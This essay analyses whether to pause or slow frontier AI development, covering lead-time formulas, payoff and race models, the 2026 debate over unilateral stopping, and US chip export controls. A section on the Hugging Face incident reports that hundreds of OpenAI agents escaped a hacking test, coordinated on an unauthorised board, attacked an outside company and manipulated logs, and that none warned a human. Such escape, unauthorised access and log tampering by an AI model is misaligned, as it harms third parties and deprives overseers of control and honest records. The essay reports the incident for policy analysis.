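Some critics of a pause expect progress to jump when it ends. Companies would keep buying chips and finding more efficient ways to use them, building up what researchers call a compute overhang, computing power that nobody has yet used for training. Suppose that each year a developer's supply of chips doubles and better methods double what it gets out of each chip. After a two-year pause, its first training run could use the equivalent of 16 times as much computing power as its last. Researchers would have skipped the models in between, in which they might have found new dangers while these were still manageable.

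This is a good reason to lift a pause in steps, for example by doubling the permitted size of a training run every few months, but a weaker reason not to pause at all. Even after the jump, developers would probably be behind where they would have been without a pause, because they would have missed two years of learning from large models. Limiting chip purchases would also reduce the overhang.

Others fear that a pause would do lasting damage to investment. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever*, wolajacy (2026) argues that only two basic forces drive AI forward, steadily improving chips and rapidly growing spending. The spending depends on momentum, and investors are easily frightened, as they were in November by the crisis over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Lost momentum would be hard to restore, so a pause would probably lead to an AI winter, a long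 period with little funding in which only the slower improvement of chips would drive progress. wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* raises the concern that a pause could last indefinitely for political reasons. It compares AI with human cloning and the editing of genes that children inherit, because it is unclear whether governments will ever lift their bans on these.

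Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is little risk that AI development would stay stopped for an extremely long time. If AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, people are unlikely to forget about it. She compares the worry to that of someone on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again.

Grace's argument is stronger for AI than it would be for cloning, which never had a large industry or many customers. Funding for AI research collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, and it recovered both times, even though AI had achieved far less than it has now. But recovery took years, and an industry can fail to come back for reasons unrelated to a ban, as happened in South Africa. The country had a second enrichment plant, which made fuel for its nuclear power station and could have kept running after the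 country dismantled its bombs. The plant closed in March 1995 because its costs were too high for an oversupplied world market.

The rush and the slump are unlikely to happen together, because an overhang builds up only if companies keep buying chips, and in a slump they stop. A short pause with a known end is more likely to cause a rush, because companies would still be earning money from existing models and many have already promised to pay for future computing. An open-ended pause is more likely to frighten investors, though the small steps taken so far have not. When Anthropic announced its 14-day waiting period and its training delay, its shares rose about 8% in early trading, according to the newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026). This is weak evidence about a real pause, because both measures were small and Amodei was also asking for a law that would slow his competitors.

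### How long would a lead last?

How long a slower leader stays ahead depends on its lead, how much it slows down, and how much its rival relies on it. Let the lead be L months, and let the leader continue at a fraction f of its former speed. Assume that the rival would otherwise move at the leader's former speed. If a share d of its progress depends on the leader's new work, it slows to 1 − d(1 − f) of that speed. Subtracting the leader's own speed, f, leaves (1 − f)(1 − d), which is how much of the lead disappears each month. The rival therefore draws level after

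L ÷ ((1 − f)(1 − d)) months.

With a six-month lead, the results are as follows.

| Leader's speed | Rival copies nothing (d = 0) | A quarter depends on the leader (d = 0.25) | Half depends on the leader (d = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop (f = 0) | 6 months | 8 months | 12 months |
| Half speed (f = 0.5) | 12 months | 16 months | 24 months |
| Three-quarters speed (f = 0.75) | 24 months | 32 months | 48 months |
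| Nine-tenths speed (f = 0.9) | 60 months | 80 months | 120 months |

A gentle slowdown and a full stop delay AI by the same amount, although the table makes the gentle slowdown look much better. A leader that runs at half speed for 12 months ends up six months behind where it would have been, and so does one that stops for six months. By the time the rival draws level, the leader has delayed the frontier by L ÷ (1 − d) months, whatever speed it chose. It can still choose when to use that delay.

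A single company can slow down for much less time, because its nearest competitor is usually closer. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) describes a fallback in case governments cannot agree on a global pause. The leading companies that take alignment seriously would stop together. Their pause would last as long as their lead over the nearest company that does not, and he gives six months and two months as possible leads. They would "burn the lead" on alignment research and release their model just before the others caught up.

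Alexander would have the companies wait until their AI is almost superintelligent, because it could then help with the research. He admits that the plan is dangerous. A month of work with a very capable model may well achieve more than a month with today's, but the companies would have to recognise that point before they passed it. They would also have to know how close their rivals were, and a two-month error could use up the whole lead.

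### What self-improvement does to the calculation

The formula assumes the rival moves at a constant speed. Recursive self-improvement breaks this assumption because each better model speeds up the work on the next one.

A leader at half speed with a six-month lead over a rival that copies nothing would stay ahead for 12 months under the formula. If AI doubles the rival's speed after two months, the rival catches up a little over five months after the slowdown begins. It closes one month of the lead in the first two months, then closes the remaining five at a rate of 1.5 a month.

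Self-improvement can also help the leader. If AI has doubled the leader's speed but not yet its rival's, the leader can return to its old pace without its lead shrinking. METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI makes this a real possibility, but only while rivals get less help from AI than Anthropic does. Rivals can also use their own models for research, or buy access to someone else's.

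Leads measured in 2026 may be a poor guide to leads in 2027. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, expects AI to automate and accelerate much of AI research in 2027, and thinks superintelligence could arrive around early 2028 without a slowdown. He argues that in many of the cases where the leading company fails to solve alignment during that acceleration, avoiding catastrophe would take a pause or aggressive pacing within the next 6 to 12 months. If he is right, a leader that waits for better estimates of its lead could miss the period when slowing down would help most.

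### Is a year or two enough?

Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree mainly about how much time is needed. Amodei thinks a year or two would help greatly because he sees current models as an "almost endless gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. Lifland thinks many years are needed, wants high confidence that superintelligent AI will be aligned, and calls the companies' plans to use AI to speed up safety research "nebulous".

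Amodei and Lifland are partly answering different questions. If a year's delay cut the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 10%, Amodei could fairly call that a great reduction in risk, and Lifland could still object that 10% was far too high. But Amodei also wrote in November that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland takes this to imply that slowing down at home would probably be enough, though he notes that Amodei never says so outright.

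Nobody can yet settle this with evidence, because there is no agreed measure of how close researchers are to solving alignment. Amodei's view is more convincing for faults that today's models already show, such as deception or attacks on other people's computers, since researchers can test whether a remedy works. Lifland's caution makes more sense for faults that might appear only in much stronger models, where success on today's models could be misleading.

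With a lead of six months to a year over China, the United States could get a delay of 6 to 12 months on its own if Chinese companies copy nothing, according to the formula, and 12 to 24 months if half their progress depends on American work. So Amodei's year or two is possible, but only if Chinese companies depend heavily on American ones or the lead is at the top of that range. These delays would use up the whole lead, which Amodei wants to keep. Staying three months ahead would halve the delay from a six-month lead.

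A five-year delay is not feasible without cooperation, because it would require 80% of Chinese progress to depend on American work if the lead is one year, or 90% if it is six months. The evidence on copying does not support figures that high. This supports Lifland's view that if alignment needs many years, China would also have to slow down.

The AI Futures Project favors an early US pause, partly to persuade China to pause too, but a failed attempt would use up some of the US lead. A complete three-month pause that failed to persuade China would cut a six-month lead to three months if Chinese companies copied nothing, or to four and a half months if half their progress depended on American work.

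## Is slowing down worthwhile if no one else follows?

If the United States pauses and China does not follow, the United States loses part of its lead, and a company that stops alone may lose its lead entirely. Slowing down alone is therefore worthwhile only if it makes the country or company that does it safer even when rivals carry on.

People who favour slowing alone say it is worthwhile even if no one else follows, because AI and weapons threaten different people. A missile mainly threatens the enemy, so a state that gives up its missiles while the enemy keeps theirs loses protection and gains little. A powerful AI model that escapes its developer's control threatens the developer too, so building one could put the developer at risk whatever its rivals do.

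### Weapons that endangered their owners

Some weapons have also harmed the countries that made them. Three workers at Fort Detrick died of infections they caught there between 1951 and 1964. In 1971 smallpox broke out in the Soviet port of Aralsk, apparently after a weapons test on an island in the Aral Sea. Ten people caught it and three died. The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk happened eight years later. When Nixon gave up biological weapons, he warned that they could cause global epidemics, which would have harmed Americans too.

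Nuclear tests did more damage at home. In 1954, an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers expected, and its fallout reached Marshall Islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. In the late 1990s, American scientists estimated that radioactive iodine from tests in Nevada would cause about 11,000 to 212,000 extra cases of thyroid cancer in the United States.

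Governments could reduce these dangers without giving up the weapon. After 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union continued designing new warheads but tested them underground, which kept most of the fallout out of the air. Alignment researchers are trying to do the same for AI by removing the danger while keeping the capability. People who want to slow down think this research will not be ready in time.

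Fallout also crossed borders. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, some of the radioactive strontium ended up in American milk. A country that stopped testing protected its people from its own fallout but not from its rival's, and the same would be true of a country that stopped developing AI.

In 1942, some physicists on the American bomb project worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone, a danger much more like the one people fear from AI. They did the calculations and concluded that it would not happen. AI researchers have no such calculation for a model that does not exist yet, so they have to judge the danger from how existing models behave.

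### The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident

The most striking evidence so far is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents that had escaped from a hacking test. OpenAI was testing thousands of agents and meant to keep them off the internet and isolated from one another.

Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an attack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on a shared message board that OpenAI had not authorised. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that roughly 700 agents were involved and that cooperating let them pursue goals none could have achieved alone.

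*The Hugging Face Incident*, an anonymous website that explains the attack, counts 1,206 agents connected to it in some way, including the 700 or so that took part. Besides attacking Hugging Face, agents manipulated logs and worked on shared infrastructure. In at least 20 transcripts, an agent considered in its written reasoning whether to join in the attack or in other cheating. Three considered warning a human, but METR found no evidence that any of them tried to. A developer therefore cannot assume that at least one agent in a large group will raise the alarm.

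Amodei accepts that the incident hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, but he is worried because the agents behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He estimated that a more capable swarm could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage if it took over the internet. Similar but less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including his own. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), which METR's president gave on 30 September, also covered patterns across the industry.

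The incident shows that a developer can lose control of its own agents without any rival being involved. It is much weaker evidence that AI could destroy its builder. The agents were trying to get a better score on a hacking test, which gave them more reason to break into computers than office work would. One incident also can't establish the probability of a catastrophe. Amodei's forecast of 6 to 12 months depends on his judgement of how fast capabilities will grow and whether safeguards will keep up.

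The victim, Hugging Face, had not built these agents or set the test. A company that slowed down could likewise be attacked by the agents of a competitor that didn't slow down.

### When is slowing alone the better choice?

A simple model of whether a leader should slow down assigns a catastrophe a loss of 1 and assumes that a leader that races is certain to keep its lead. The expected loss from racing is then p, the chance of a catastrophe at full speed.

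A leader that slows down faces a smaller risk, s, if it stays ahead. But there is a chance q that a rival overtakes it. The rival then causes a catastrophe with probability c, which costs the restrained leader 1 as well. If the rival wins safely, the leader suffers a smaller loss, L, such as lost income or living under a hostile power's influence. On average, slowing costs

(1 − q)s + q(c + (1 − c)L).

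Suppose that racing carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, and that slowing reduces the risk to 8% if the leader stays ahead but raises it to 25% if the rival overtakes. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 1 and a safe victory for the rival as a loss of 0.3, the expected loss from being overtaken is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.3, or 0.475. The expected loss from slowing is 0.08 if the leader is certain to stay ahead, and it rises by about 0.004 for each percentage point of q, the chance that the rival overtakes. Racing has an expected loss of 0.20, so slowing is better as long as q is below about 30%.

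All these numbers are illustrative. The table shows how the limit on q changes with them.

| Case | p | s | c | L | Slowing is better if q is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 30% |
| Less dangerous AI | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 7% |
| Pure weapon | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | Never better |
| Slowing does not reduce the risk | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.3 | Never better |
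| Rival's safe victory does little harm | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 58% |
| Catastrophe nearly certain for anyone who races | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.3 | 91% |

A pure weapon poses no danger to its builder, so giving it up brings no safety and risks losing to the rival. States have nevertheless given up weapons, mostly because L was close to zero for them. The United States still had nuclear weapons when it renounced biological weapons in 1969, and South Africa no longer faced the threat that its nuclear bombs were supposed to deter. Small savings or diplomatic gains were therefore enough to justify giving the weapons up. L may be large for AI, so the case for slowing alone has to rest on how much safer slowing makes the leader.

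Danger to oneself is not enough to justify restraint, because a catastrophe caused by a rival would also harm the party that held back. If it did not, the loss from being overtaken would be only 0.225 in the first case, and slowing would be better for q up to about 83%. The shared danger lowers that limit to 30%. For the same reason, Anthropic warned in June 2026 that slowing alone could reduce overall safety if less cautious developers kept going, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026).

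When catastrophe is nearly certain for anyone who races, a leader loses little by slowing down, so the limit rises to 91%. But the benefit may also be small. If q is 80%, slowing down reduces the expected loss only from 0.90 to about 0.86.

Assuming that racing is certain to keep the lead overstates the case for racing. If the leader has a 10% chance of being overtaken even at full speed, the limit in the first case rises from 30% to 37%. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, and rejects the common view that racing is in a state's own interest whatever the other side does.

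### What do published race models find?

In the model above, the rival's behaviour is fixed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead lets every team choose how careful to be. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, so being more careful slows a team down. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. A disaster leaves every team with nothing, while a success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the others. The paper calls e "enmity", and it plays the same role as L.

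Suppose first that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. With n equal teams, each has a 1/n chance of winning. Cutting safety by a tiny amount x raises that chance by x/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth e times the safety level. But the cut also makes the team's AI more dangerous if it wins, which reduces the team's expected payoff by x/n. The gain and loss balance at a safety level of μ ÷ (e × n), capped at 1.

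With two teams, μ = 1 and the highest enmity, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the risk is 80%. If two teams mind losing only half as much, the risk falls to zero. When capability hardly matters and winning depends on taking fewer precautions, every team drops all its precautions, even though they would all lose everything in a disaster.

If all the teams can see one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity between teams. To overtake the leader, the second team would have to set its safety level lower than the leader's by at least the size of the lead, and beyond a certain point it would rather let the leader win. With an enmity of 0.3, a lead of 0.15 allows a safety level of 0.5, and a lead of 0.3 allows complete safety. A leader can therefore be somewhat cautious on its own, and more so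 if losing would not be a disaster for the follower. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two states, likewise finds that a frontrunner may pause from a position of strength, while a laggard is tempted to cut corners.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. In their two-team example, the risk rises from 50% to 67% when each team knows its own capabilities, and it is also 67% when everyone's are public. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, conclude nearly the opposite. In their model, hiding new capabilities makes restraint harder to sustain because a firm can build up a lead before its rival responds. The results differ because teams in the older model choose once, whereas firms in the newer one can change speed at any time. Real developers can also change speed, so the newer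 model is the better guide to whether they should be open about their progress.

In the model, two firms care only about profit, and a disaster would end the profits of both. The risk of disaster depends on how far the more advanced firm has moved ahead of safety research. If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is intermediate, they may either keep racing or keep pace with safety research, depending on what each expects of the other. If it is high enough, only keeping pace can last. Suppose that profits grow 20% a year when both firms race, and that safety research advances at half the firms' top speed. Keeping pace with it lowers their annual profit growth by 10 percentage points, so both are better off doing so together if racing carries a constant disaster risk of more than 10% a year.

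In this model, the leader may pause while its rival races to catch up. The rival adds no danger until it passes the leader, so the leader can wait for safety research without raising the risk. Once they are level, both pause, unless they are already so far ahead of safety research that most of the danger exists and one more step adds little. In that case they race, so restraint that starts too late may not last.

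Other models are less encouraging. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the catastrophe harms every player equally, so it cancels out of the choice between waiting and going ahead, and the players race however bad it would be. The same happens in the payoff model if p, s and c are all equal, because slowing then changes who wins but not the chance of disaster. Amodei and most advocates of slowing believe that a more careful developer is safer, and if they are right, the result does not hold.

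The risk of disaster may not be enough to stop a race, even if it falls only on developers who play unsafe. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a developer who always plays safe against an unsafe rival earns 5.4 points, while two unsafe developers earn 68 each if they avoid disaster. Playing unsafe is the better reply to an unsafe rival unless the risk of disaster is above about 92%. Restraint takes much less risk to justify when the rival also plays safe, since playing safe is then better once the risk is above about 52%.

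A government that counts all its citizens' losses also has more reason to slow down than a company acting for its shareholders, because the company can lose no more than its own value, however many people its AI harms. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) measures the harm to others that a company neglects separately from impatience for profit and the contest to finish first.

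### Alexander's case against stopping unilaterally

In late 2026, people who mostly agree that AI could be catastrophic began arguing publicly about these questions. The dispute began on 31 October, when Alexander criticised what he called SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". As he describes it, SURA holds that companies that take alignment seriously must stop at once, even if they expect others to race on. It also holds that their employees should resign, including those who work on alignment, and that a country that understands the danger should restrict AI whatever China does.

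He supports a global pause and hopes it would last for decades, but he objects to having no plan in case it never comes. The fallback described earlier, in which careful companies spend their lead on alignment at the last moment, works only if those companies are ahead and have good safety teams. If they stop now and their best people leave, less careful companies will make the final decisions. He thinks that until about 2023 most people in AI safety were preparing for this fallback, and that newer members do not know anyone took it seriously.

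The payoff model supports him on a permanent, unconditional stop. If nobody follows, the rival is certain to take the lead, so with the numbers from the first case the loss is 0.475 instead of 0.20. If a joint pause would reduce the risk to 5%, the company would need about a 65% chance of being followed for a permanent stop to be worthwhile, and few people think the chance is that high.

His fallback depends on having a large enough lead. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a LessWrong post, CA23 (2026) argues that Anthropic's lead may be less than a month. That is very little time to fix a serious fault in a new kind of model. CA23 also thinks Anthropic is already following much the same strategy, racing to the most capable AI it can control and then pausing for alignment research.

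Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, argues that anyone helping to make something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. He accepts that a global pause may well fail and that much of humanity's chance then depends on the fallback, and he calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he doubts that most calls to stop would damage the fallback. For example, an employee who resigns and explains why may alarm politicians and also make the remaining companies more careful. He expects reasonable versions of SURA to help even if no global pause follows, though he admits that extreme versions could hurt.

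The two writers disagree partly about scale. One resignation hardly changes who is in the lead, so even a small effect on public opinion could matter more. But if half of a company's safety researchers left, the loss could seriously affect its models. Neither writer has good evidence of how many people would resign or how governments would react.

### Conditional pauses

Irving replied on 3 November that Alexander was attacking a weak version of the idea. Irving defends a conditional pause, in which a company stops capability research, says publicly that it wants others to join, and resumes if they do not. The AI Futures Project's plan for an early American pause applies the same idea to a country.

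A conditional pause is a much smaller gamble. Suppose it reduces the risk only from 20% to 18%, because it is short, and carries a 10% chance of losing the lead. If nobody follows, the expected loss is 0.9 × 0.18 + 0.1 × 0.475, or about 0.21, slightly more than the 0.20 from racing. But if others joining would reduce the risk to 5%, a 6% chance that they join is enough to make the pause worthwhile. If the chance of losing the lead were below about 7%, the pause would be worthwhile even if nobody joined.

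The two writers also disagree about which promise is easier to get from a company. Alexander would like companies to agree to pause if others do, which looks easier than persuading one to go first. Irving thinks it is harder, because stopping training on a set date is simpler to carry out than a conditional promise. To keep a conditional promise, a company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' behaviour and motives, which companies seldom do.

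His own plan has a similar problem at the end of the pause, when the company has to decide whether anyone has followed. The company could make this easier by announcing a date on which it will resume unless named competitors have stopped under outside inspection. Competitors might just wait for the date, but the company would not have to guess their intentions, and it would know in advance the most it could lose.

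### Who counts as the careful side?

On 28 November, in *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) made a moral objection to Alexander's fallback. Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, says he has only medium confidence in his argument. He thinks the fallback differs greatly in tone from openly nationalist calls for America to win the AI race but amounts to the same plan: "we are the good guys", so we should build dangerous AI before the bad guys do. He appeals to a principle he learned partly from Alexander's essays, that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted that way. If a company may speed up because it considers itself responsible, every company that sees itself that way will speed up.

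Two competitors can each believe that the other is more dangerous, but at most one of them can be right. In the payoff model, this mistake matters less than exaggerating L, the harm from a rival's safe victory. If the rival is no more dangerous than the leader at full speed, c falls from 0.25 to 0.20, and the limit on q rises only from 30% to 33%. If L is really 0.1 and not 0.3, the limit rises to about 49%. Buterin has some sympathy for Chinese and other companies that publish open weights, so he would presumably put L lower than an American official would.

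Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, takes the loss to a rival more seriously. He works at Anthropic but wrote the paper in a personal capacity in March, before the dispute began. He warns that restraint could give ground to authoritarian governments, concentrate power in whoever runs the controls, or provoke a backlash without making anyone safer. He still supports serious efforts to restrain AI. He argues that critics who admit humanity might need a slowdown to survive, but refuse to prepare one, are in effect saying that in such a case "our plan is to die".

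Alexander answered Buterin with analogies, which Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*. He would like every country to disarm, but does not think any country should give up all its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. He also would not ask Ukraine to surrender on the grounds that war is evil. He repeats that he would first try for a pause by everyone, and then for one among the most careful companies.

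The history of weapons supports his view here, since South Africa and the United States gave up weapons they no longer needed. But he also thinks AI might turn on its developers, and his analogies leave out that danger, since a country that keeps a nuclear arsenal as a deterrent does not expect the arsenal to turn on it.

In one of Pace's examples, firing more than 100 nuclear weapons would fill the sky with smoke and starve everyone on Earth. One country is secretly building enough of them to threaten the world with extinction and seize power, and another starts doing the same to get there first. Pace asks whether anyone should reward the second country for its better intentions. He expects the answer to be no, and he would treat an AI company that joins the race for safety's sake the same way.

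His example fits AI only if the second country is about as likely as the first to cause the disaster. Alexander's fallback assumes that a careful company with time to spare would be considerably safer. If so, keeping it in the lead could save many lives, but if nobody knows how to make such an AI safe, it hardly matters who wins. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about how much a careful company would achieve with a few months of alignment research.

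### Is it too early to pause?

The economics blogger Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, agrees with Alexander but is much less worried about the near future. He sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone for at least three years. He argues that a self-interested AI would not try, because without robots to run its power stations and factories it would not survive for long after destroying humanity. He also rules out a sudden leap in capability, because each new generation of models has needed far more computing than the last. He expects AI to cause billions of dollars of damage through hacking, which he regards as a big mess but not the end of civilisation.

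On those assumptions, a pause today would waste the lead of the more careful companies. He argues that they will need it later, so that they can monitor their models and delay work when one does something alarming without falling behind. He compares a pause now with OpenAI's decision in 2019 to hold back GPT-2, a weak model by later standards, for fear of misuse. Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work with AI, sponsored the post, though he says his views are his own.

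In the payoff model, Decker's view means that p is small for now, and the limit on q would be 7% or lower. But he may be wrong about three years. His argument about robots does not apply to an AI that causes a catastrophe by mistake or without planning to survive it, and he himself mentions hacking that could convince great powers they are at war. METR's finding that AI nearly doubled the pace of improvement at Anthropic makes a sudden leap harder to rule out, though it does not prove that one is coming. Decker also expects AI monitors to catch agents that misbehave. In the Hugging Face attack, no agent is known to have tried to warn a human, although OpenAI had not assigned those agents to monitor one another.

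Amodei's forecast of a dangerous swarm within 6 to 12 months does not directly contradict Decker's three-year figure, because Amodei was describing damage to the internet, not extinction. If hundreds of billions of dollars of damage counts as a catastrophe, we can infer little from Decker's figure about how soon one might happen.

Decker's last objection is that nobody will ever know for certain that alignment has succeeded, so a pause until then would never end. This is a fair criticism of a pause that waits for proof, but not of a conditional pause with a fixed end. It also applies equally to the plan he prefers, because a company that saves its lead for later will still have to decide without proof whether its model is safe enough to release, with a competitor close behind.

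Waiting also works only if developers recognise the right moment and can still stop. Because this is uncertain, Carlsmith proposes to start "building the brakes" now, so that a pause is possible if the evidence gets worse. A company could decide in advance which research it would halt, who could give the order and what would make it resume. It would lose almost none of its lead by doing this, even if Decker is right about the next three years.

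## Does control of advanced chips give leverage that renouncing states lacked?

A country that slows its AI development alone risks being overtaken. The United States may be able to reduce that risk by slowing its rival too, because American companies and a few allies control most of what goes into advanced AI chips.

Sweden had no such leverage. After it gave up its bomb programme in the 1960s, it could not stop the Soviet Union, across the Baltic Sea, from building more warheads. South Africa dismantled its six bombs but could not limit any other country's weapons. Each had to judge whether it could accept whatever its rivals did next.

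Most of the countries that could withhold nuclear technology kept their own weapons. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. The next year, seven exporting countries began meeting in London to agree on what they would sell and on what terms. Four of them (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France) had nuclear weapons. Three states that renounced nuclear weapons joined later, Sweden and Switzerland by 1978 and South Africa in 1995, but each could withhold only its own goods. Kahn and Horowitz, writing in AI Frontiers, call the whole nonproliferation system essentially an export cartel. The states that gave up weapons were mostly not the ones that denied them to others. If the United States slowed its own AI development and backed that with chip controls, it would play both roles.

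### From lithography machine to data centre

A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain controlled by so few suppliers that they can deny it to others. AI chips depend on several chokepoints.

Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML has ever sold machines that use it. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses these machines to manufacture most of the world's leading AI chips, which American companies such as Nvidia design. An AI processor also needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside it to supply data fast enough. Cloud companies install the finished chips in data centres by the tens of thousands and either use them or rent them out.

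| Step | Main suppliers | Governments with most control | China's alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML, with German mirrors and American light sources | Netherlands, United States | Older machines, and a prototype |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan, United States | SMIC |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | CXMT, which is still catching up |
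| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google | United States | Huawei and smaller firms |
| Data centres | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle | United States and host countries | Its own cloud companies, and rented capacity abroad |

The American government can regulate much of this chain abroad. Under its foreign direct product rule, it claims authority over many goods that foreign companies make with American technology or software, including chips from TSMC's factories in Taiwan.

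Controls on these steps work at different speeds. If the Netherlands stopped selling lithography machines, the existing ones would go on printing chips for years. A ban on chip sales limits the growth of a rival's compute within months, but the rival keeps the chips it has. Cutting off rented compute takes effect as soon as the operator closes the account.

### How American controls have changed

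The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The controls have since grown "in fits and starts", according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the latest rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Rule for worldwide licensing of AI chips and some model weights | Tighter |
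| May 2025 | Government announces that it will not enforce that rule | Looser |
| September 2025 | Controls extended to affiliates of blacklisted companies | Tighter |
| November 2025 | That extension suspended for a year | Looser |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for sales of Nvidia's H200 to China | Looser |
| November 2026 | Licences needed to supply data centres that rent computing to Chinese companies | Tighter |

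The worldwide scheme was the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls. The Trump administration dropped it in practice within months but did not formally withdraw it until November 2026. In the meantime, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips reached data centres used by Chinese AI companies, according to a Reuters report on AsiaOne, *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026).

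A notice in the Federal Register (2025) suspended the affiliates rule until 9 November 2026. The suspension was part of a trade truce in which China suspended new controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and chipmaking equipment. China therefore controls a chokepoint too, and the United States loosened a technology control to keep access to these metals.

The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that officials would refuse to license the H200, a chip released in 2024, for sale to China. The seller must show that the exports will not delay American orders or take up factory capacity that American customers need. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of those to customers in the United States. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the third quarter of 2026,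 according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At about $30,000 each, that would be roughly 80,000 chips. Nvidia had stopped shipping them by November.

The November rule closes a gap in these sales controls. A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could often rent one in Malaysia or Thailand. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold is about 760 H100s by the rule's measure of chip speed. The hidden training run described earlier would need about 290,000 H100s. Splitting it among some 380 data centres would keep each one under the threshold, but the run would still exceed it because the rule adds together data centres that share their work over a network.

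Operators already serving Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. Shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil also need a licence, unless the buyer is American. The rule exempts systems that online retailers and social media companies use to recommend products and posts. Alibaba and ByteDance run such businesses and also develop AI, so officials will have to find out what they use their rented chips for.

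Enforcement depends on political will. The Commerce Department's own announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Treasury Secretary Bessent said that four agencies, but not the Commerce Department, had wanted to blacklist Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips. The Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed and six other companies on 23 November. A week earlier, Megaspeed had said that it complied with all applicable laws.

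### How many chips get through, and how many China makes

The best-known estimate of smuggling, published in June 2025 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, is that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The wide range reflects how little outsiders know. In November 2026, Fortune referred to a single $2.5 billion smuggling scandal, so the larger figures are at least plausible.

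China's own production is also uncertain. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of American export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. SMIC, the main Chinese manufacturer, gets fewer working chips from each wafer than TSMC, and the chips perform worse, according to the AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*. The group expects SMIC to still be catching up in 2027 and 2028, and China to rely on some smuggling to keep pace. TSMC has also accidentally added to China's supply. In 2024 analysts found TSMC-made parts in a Huawei AI chip, four years after American rules barred TSMC from supplying Huawei.

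The size of the US lead in total compute depends on what one counts. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the US share at 77% and China's at 12%, a ratio of about 6 to 1. The Hoover Institution's *America and China* put the ratio at roughly 7 to 1 in November 2026. Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, on Astral Codex Ten, put it at 10 to 1 and growing.

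Whether the gap keeps growing depends on both governments. *Recursive Self-Denial*, by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China's economy, compares two American policies. In one, Trump lets Chinese companies rent computing from large American cloud providers. In the other, he enforces the controls strictly and ends H200 sales. The figures below compare the computing installed in the United States with all the computing available to Chinese companies, including what they rent abroad.

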